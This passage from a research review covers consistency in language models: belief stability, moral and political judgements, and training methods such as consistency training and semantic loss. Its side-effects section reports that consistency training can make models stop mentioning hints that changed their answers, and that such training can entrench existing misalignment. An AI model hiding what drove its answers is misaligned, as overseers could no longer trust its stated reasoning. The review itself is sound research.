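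Across 12 open models, a belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. To test whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged each one three times in conversation. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, but the interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11. The typical difference was about one to three percentage points of probability per challenge. Movement included increases in support as well as decreases, so it does not measure how often models give in.

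High stability is not always desirable because, as Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that survives all counterevidence would score well. A consistency layer could still use stability alongside confidence to choose which answer to overturn, though no one appears to have tried this. Doing so would take many readings, since 1,000 beliefs make 999,000 ordered pairs.

### Moral judgements

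Even without agreed moral rules, a researcher can check whether a model applies a given ethical stance consistently. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on deontology (judging acts by rules), utilitarianism (judging acts by their outcomes) and virtue ethics (considering the agent's character). The scenarios involved conflicts, such as one between telling the truth and preventing harm. Each model answered three versions of the question for each scenario and stance, which gave three pairs of answers to compare.

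The answers were free text, so human annotators and Gemini-based AI agents translated them into modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory (O), permissible (P) and forbidden (F). For example, "You must tell her the truth" becomes O(truth), and "A white lie would be fine" becomes P(not truth). These contradict each other because if an act is obligatory, leaving it out is not permissible.

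Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions in up to 78% of pairs. With three pairs per scenario, a single model's rate for one scenario and stance can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the 78% must combine several results, for example seven contradictory pairs out of nine. Simple yes/no verdicts alone can't produce this figure, because at least two of any three verdicts agree, and so at most two of the three pairs (67%) can conflict. Some answers must have contradicted each other on more than one point.

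Long answers contain many such points, and the translation can introduce an error at each one. For example, dropping the condition from "A white lie would be fine if the truth put her in danger" could create a false contradiction. Suppose each pair of answers contains ten comparable points and the translation creates a false contradiction in 5% of them. About 40% of the pairs would then appear contradictory even if none were (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5% rate is plausible, because 5 to 9% of the formulas in Salla and colleagues' system were wrong, and that system dealt with much simpler subjects.

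Nokhiz and colleagues also varied the moral tension slightly across the three questions, as well as the wording. A utilitarian should change her verdict if a new version makes the harm greater. The prompts assigned the stance, so the results show how well a model can apply a given theory, which may have little to do with the values it expresses when the prompt doesn't assign a stance.

A consistency layer could enforce some moral rules, such as that no act is both permissible and forbidden, without choosing a moral theory. Making a model treat similar cases alike is harder, because people first have to agree on which differences matter. An organisation could choose a stance and write its rules into a solver, but no published system appears to correct a model's moral judgements in this way.

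### Political opinions

*Do Words Reflect Beliefs?* (2025) examined how firmly 12 models hold political opinions on 19 economic policies. When challenged with counterarguments, left-leaning models stayed consistent in 58 to 95% of cases and right-leaning models in 68 to 89%. Firmness depended on the topic and did not always follow the usual political divisions. For example, a model might strongly defend private healthcare but easily change its position on progressive taxation.

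The study also tried to distinguish real opinions from pretended ones with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. This gave an AUROC of 0.78. However, the ground-truth labels were predictions from the study's own method, so the score shows how well two indirect measures agree.

A model may change its view after a counterargument because it is yielding to pressure or because the argument is good. Counting every change as inconsistency rewards models for ignoring good arguments. To judge such changes, a consistency layer would need a record of each argument and an agreed standard for how much it should count, but people who disagree about progressive taxation often disagree about that standard too.

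## Does training for consistency cover more than prompting does?

A consistency layer leaves the model unchanged but needs extra queries for every answer. Training changes the model once, after which each question needs only one query. If a layer makes 50 queries per question and training uses as much compute as 490,000 queries, training uses less compute overall after 10,000 questions. However, training requires access to the model's weights or to a company's fine-tuning service, and it can unintentionally change other behaviour.

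Training could also reduce contradictions that no rule covers, if the model learned to answer consistently in general. That depends on whether training against one kind of inconsistency reduces other kinds. When Elazar and colleagues trained BERT to be more consistent, the improvement carried over to new relations, but they only looked at consistency under rewording.

### Matching answers across prompts

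Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. They gave Llama 3.2 1B pairs of questions that differed only in the user's stated gender, such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl". The model wrote several replies to each, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward was

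R = α × (information score) + β × (stability score)

with α + β = 1. The information score rises with the entropy of the symbols in a reply, and the stability score rises as the entropies of the two replies get closer.

This reward doesn't compare the meanings of the replies. "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" and "The Rhine is longer than the Danube" contain the same symbols, so they have the same entropy and get a perfect stability score.

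There was also little inconsistency to remove. On job questions, the average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap between men and women shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. Neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and 0.16). Prabhune and colleagues also tested 51 questions individually. Three showed a significant difference before training and two afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three. They left paraphrases to future work.

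A better reward would compare the answers themselves. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many replies to each prompt and measure p, the share that give a certain answer. If the target share is m, each reply gets the reward

r = −(p − m) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the reply gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. They used the method to make models ignore misleading hints, with the share for the prompt without the hint as the target. They point out that the target could also be the average over all the prompts, which would suit rewordings because no wording is the standard one.

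Suppose a model answers yes to "Is a swallow a bird?" 90% of the time and to "Do swallows belong to the birds?" 50% of the time, so the average is 70%. For the second wording, the reward is 0.10 for a yes and −0.10 for a no, which pushes the model towards the right answer. For the first, it is −0.02 for a yes and 0.18 for a no. Because the reward measures agreement rather than truth, training would make the model worse on the wording it handled well.

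### Penalising broken rules

Training can also use the kind of rules that a consistency layer enforces. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a penalty for a set of probabilities that conflicts with a rule:

L = −log Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pⱼ)

The sum covers every combination of true and false statements that satisfies the rule. In each combination, the first product covers the true statements and the second covers the false ones. If the statements are independent, the penalty is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds.

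Suppose a model gives "A swallow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "A swallow is a fish" 0.6. The rule that nothing is both holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, so the penalty is 0.78. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering either probability, but the gradient on the "fish" logit is four times as large as the gradient on the "bird" logit. Training therefore tends to overturn the less confident answer, as a MaxSAT solver does, but firmly rejecting both statements would also satisfy the rule.

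Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large with this penalty and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs (logically consistent language models). The trained model was more accurate and more consistent than the original on entities that were not in the training data. When trained on only 5 to 10% of the facts, it also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on conclusions it had not seen. With 75% of the facts, ordinary fine-tuning caught up because the model could learn most of the conclusions directly. These results show that the gains transfer to new entities, but do not show that they transfer to new kinds of inconsistency.

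### Beliefs that hold in a new context

Xu and colleagues trained a model to keep its answer when other text appears in the prompt. They suspected that a fact is more secure if the model also knows related facts, so they defined a score called neighbour-consistency belief:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and the other values are the corresponding shares for m related questions. Suppose a model always names the Danube as the longest river in the European Union. If it answers three related questions correctly 90%, 40% and 10% of the time, the score is 0.33. If those shares are 90%, 90% and 80%, the score is 0.87. The score is named for consistency but is based on correct answers, so a coherent set of false beliefs would score zero.

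Among facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, the score predicted how well its answers resisted pressure. When other speakers in the prompt supported a wrong answer or discussed it favourably, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 25.7 points on the 35% with the lowest. The three other models showed similar differences.

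Xu and colleagues propose Structure-Aware Training, which starts with a model that has already learned the facts and makes two copies. One copy stays fixed and receives each question by itself. The other receives the question after related or irrelevant text, and training moves its answer probabilities towards those of the fixed copy. If the fixed copy gives "Danube" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it only 0.6 after the added text, training raises the 0.6 towards 0.9.

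The test used 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had initially got wrong. The table compares the method with two ways of fine-tuning on extra questions and answers. "Sources" are misleading texts attributed to sources such as friends, blogs and academic papers.

| Training | No pressure | Other speakers | Sources | Average under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Paraphrases of the fact | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% | 30.9% |
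| Questions with supporting context | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 60.6% |

Xu and colleagues say that their method makes newly learned facts about 30% less brittle. They seem to mean percentage points, since accuracy under pressure is 27 to 30 points higher than with the other two methods. Their method loses 32.4 points of accuracy under pressure, 47% less than the 61.5 points lost with paraphrases. These tests added only misleading or irrelevant text, so they can't show whether the trained model would still accept a genuine correction.

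### Does one kind of training help with another?

The most direct evidence comes from an older model, GPT-3.5. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried to make it reason the same way whether or not the prompt contained a misleading hint. They took its reasoning on a plain question, added a hint to the question, such as a user's suggestion that B is correct, and trained the model to produce the original reasoning anyway. This method needs no correct answers, because the model generates its own training data.

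They trained the model only on prompts with suggested answers and then tested nine kinds of hint. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had further training on its own replies to plain questions.

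| Hint | Before | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Solved example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight hints not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average effect of the new hints fell by 37%, compared with 12% for the control. When Chua and colleagues trained on a single version of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the reduction was only 20%.

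The benefit did not extend to reworded questions. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the ten answers. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards. It was also 1.10 bits for the control, so the hint training made no difference. GPT-4 scored lower, at 0.76 bits, which shows there was room to improve.

Chua and colleagues suggest that training didn't help with the order of options because the prompt contains no specific text that the model can learn to ignore. The same explanation would fit rewording. A model can ignore "I think the answer is B", but it can't ignore a paraphrase, which changes the wording of the question itself.

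Xu and colleagues' results suggest a gap in the opposite direction. Training on paraphrases of a fact brought accuracy to 92.4%, but accuracy fell to 30.9% under pressure. This evidence is weaker because they didn't measure whether training on paraphrases made answers agree across wordings.

Newer results show that even transfer between hints is unreliable. Imran and colleagues trained two models to ignore arguments for wrong answers. With Chua and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1 8B also became less susceptible, on average, to five other kinds of hint. Average susceptibility did not clearly change for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because the model became more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its own. Imran and colleagues' own method, rate matching, reduced average susceptibility in both models. They did not test it on reworded questions, so it is uncertain whether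 it would succeed where the earlier method failed.

Agreement between answers also doesn't show that the model represents the two prompts in the same way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared Chua and colleagues' method with one that trains a model's internal activations to match. Both methods made models about equally resistant to answers suggested in the prompt. But training Gemma 3 4B to give matching replies moved its activations for the two prompts further apart. If beliefs are internal states, then more stable answers may not indicate a more stable belief.

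### Training compared with an instruction

A simple instruction may work as well as training. Huang, Kwak and An tested both on six models in the last experiment of *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Findings of ACL 2026). They trained each model on 400 cases in which it had given in to persuasion, paired with replies that named the persuasive tactic and kept the right answer. They also told the untrained models to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". The table shows the share of cases in which four rounds of persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

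| Model | Neither | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Training outperformed the instruction on three models, by 4 to 7 points, and did worse on the other three. The Llama models gained almost nothing from training on their own failures. Part of the difference between models may come from the training method, since Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o mini and QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the rest. The method can't explain why Mistral improved much more than Llama, because both were trained with QLoRA.

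The trained resistance also depended on the response format. Asking for a confidence score with each answer lowered Mistral's figure from 79.3% to 51.2% when it had been trained, but only from 72.1% to 71.1% when it was given the instruction. As in Xu and colleagues' tests, all the persuasion favoured wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

### Side effects

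Training a model to ignore hints can make it ignore information it should use. After Chua and colleagues' training, GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the control on ordinary questions, but its accuracy on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models learn to follow cues less without learning which ones to follow.

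Consistency training can also hide why a model gave an answer. Chua and colleagues' method trains models on reasoning taken from a prompt without a hint, so that reasoning never mentions one. Imran and colleagues found that models trained this way mentioned hints less often, even when the hint had changed their answer. Rate matching largely avoided this because it scores only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize mentioning the hint.

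Finally, a model trained on its own answers can learn its own mistakes. If it says a swallow is a fish when asked plainly, training teaches it to say so in other contexts too. According to Imran and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) showed that such training can worsen harmful tendencies a model already has. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in their safety tests by using only prompts the model already handled well. For factual beliefs, that would require knowing the right answers, and not needing them is one of the method's main attractions.

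### Training and a layer on the same model

Calanzone and colleagues also compared training against a consistency layer, ConCoRD. Macaw-Large trained on the rules was more accurate and more consistent than the same model with ConCoRD. But the two methods started with different information, since the training penalty needs supplied rules and ConCoRD does not. It is unknown whether the result would hold for a current model.

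The other training studies described here did not use a layer, so they don't show whether combining training with a layer would help. A test could compare four versions of one model (unchanged, trained, with a layer, and with both) on facts and wordings left out of training. It should measure accuracy as well as consistency, because training might remove the contradictions that a layer uses to find mistakes. For example, if training leads the model to answer that a swallow is a fish with gills and not a bird, its answers are wrong but consistent, so the layer has no contradiction to correct.
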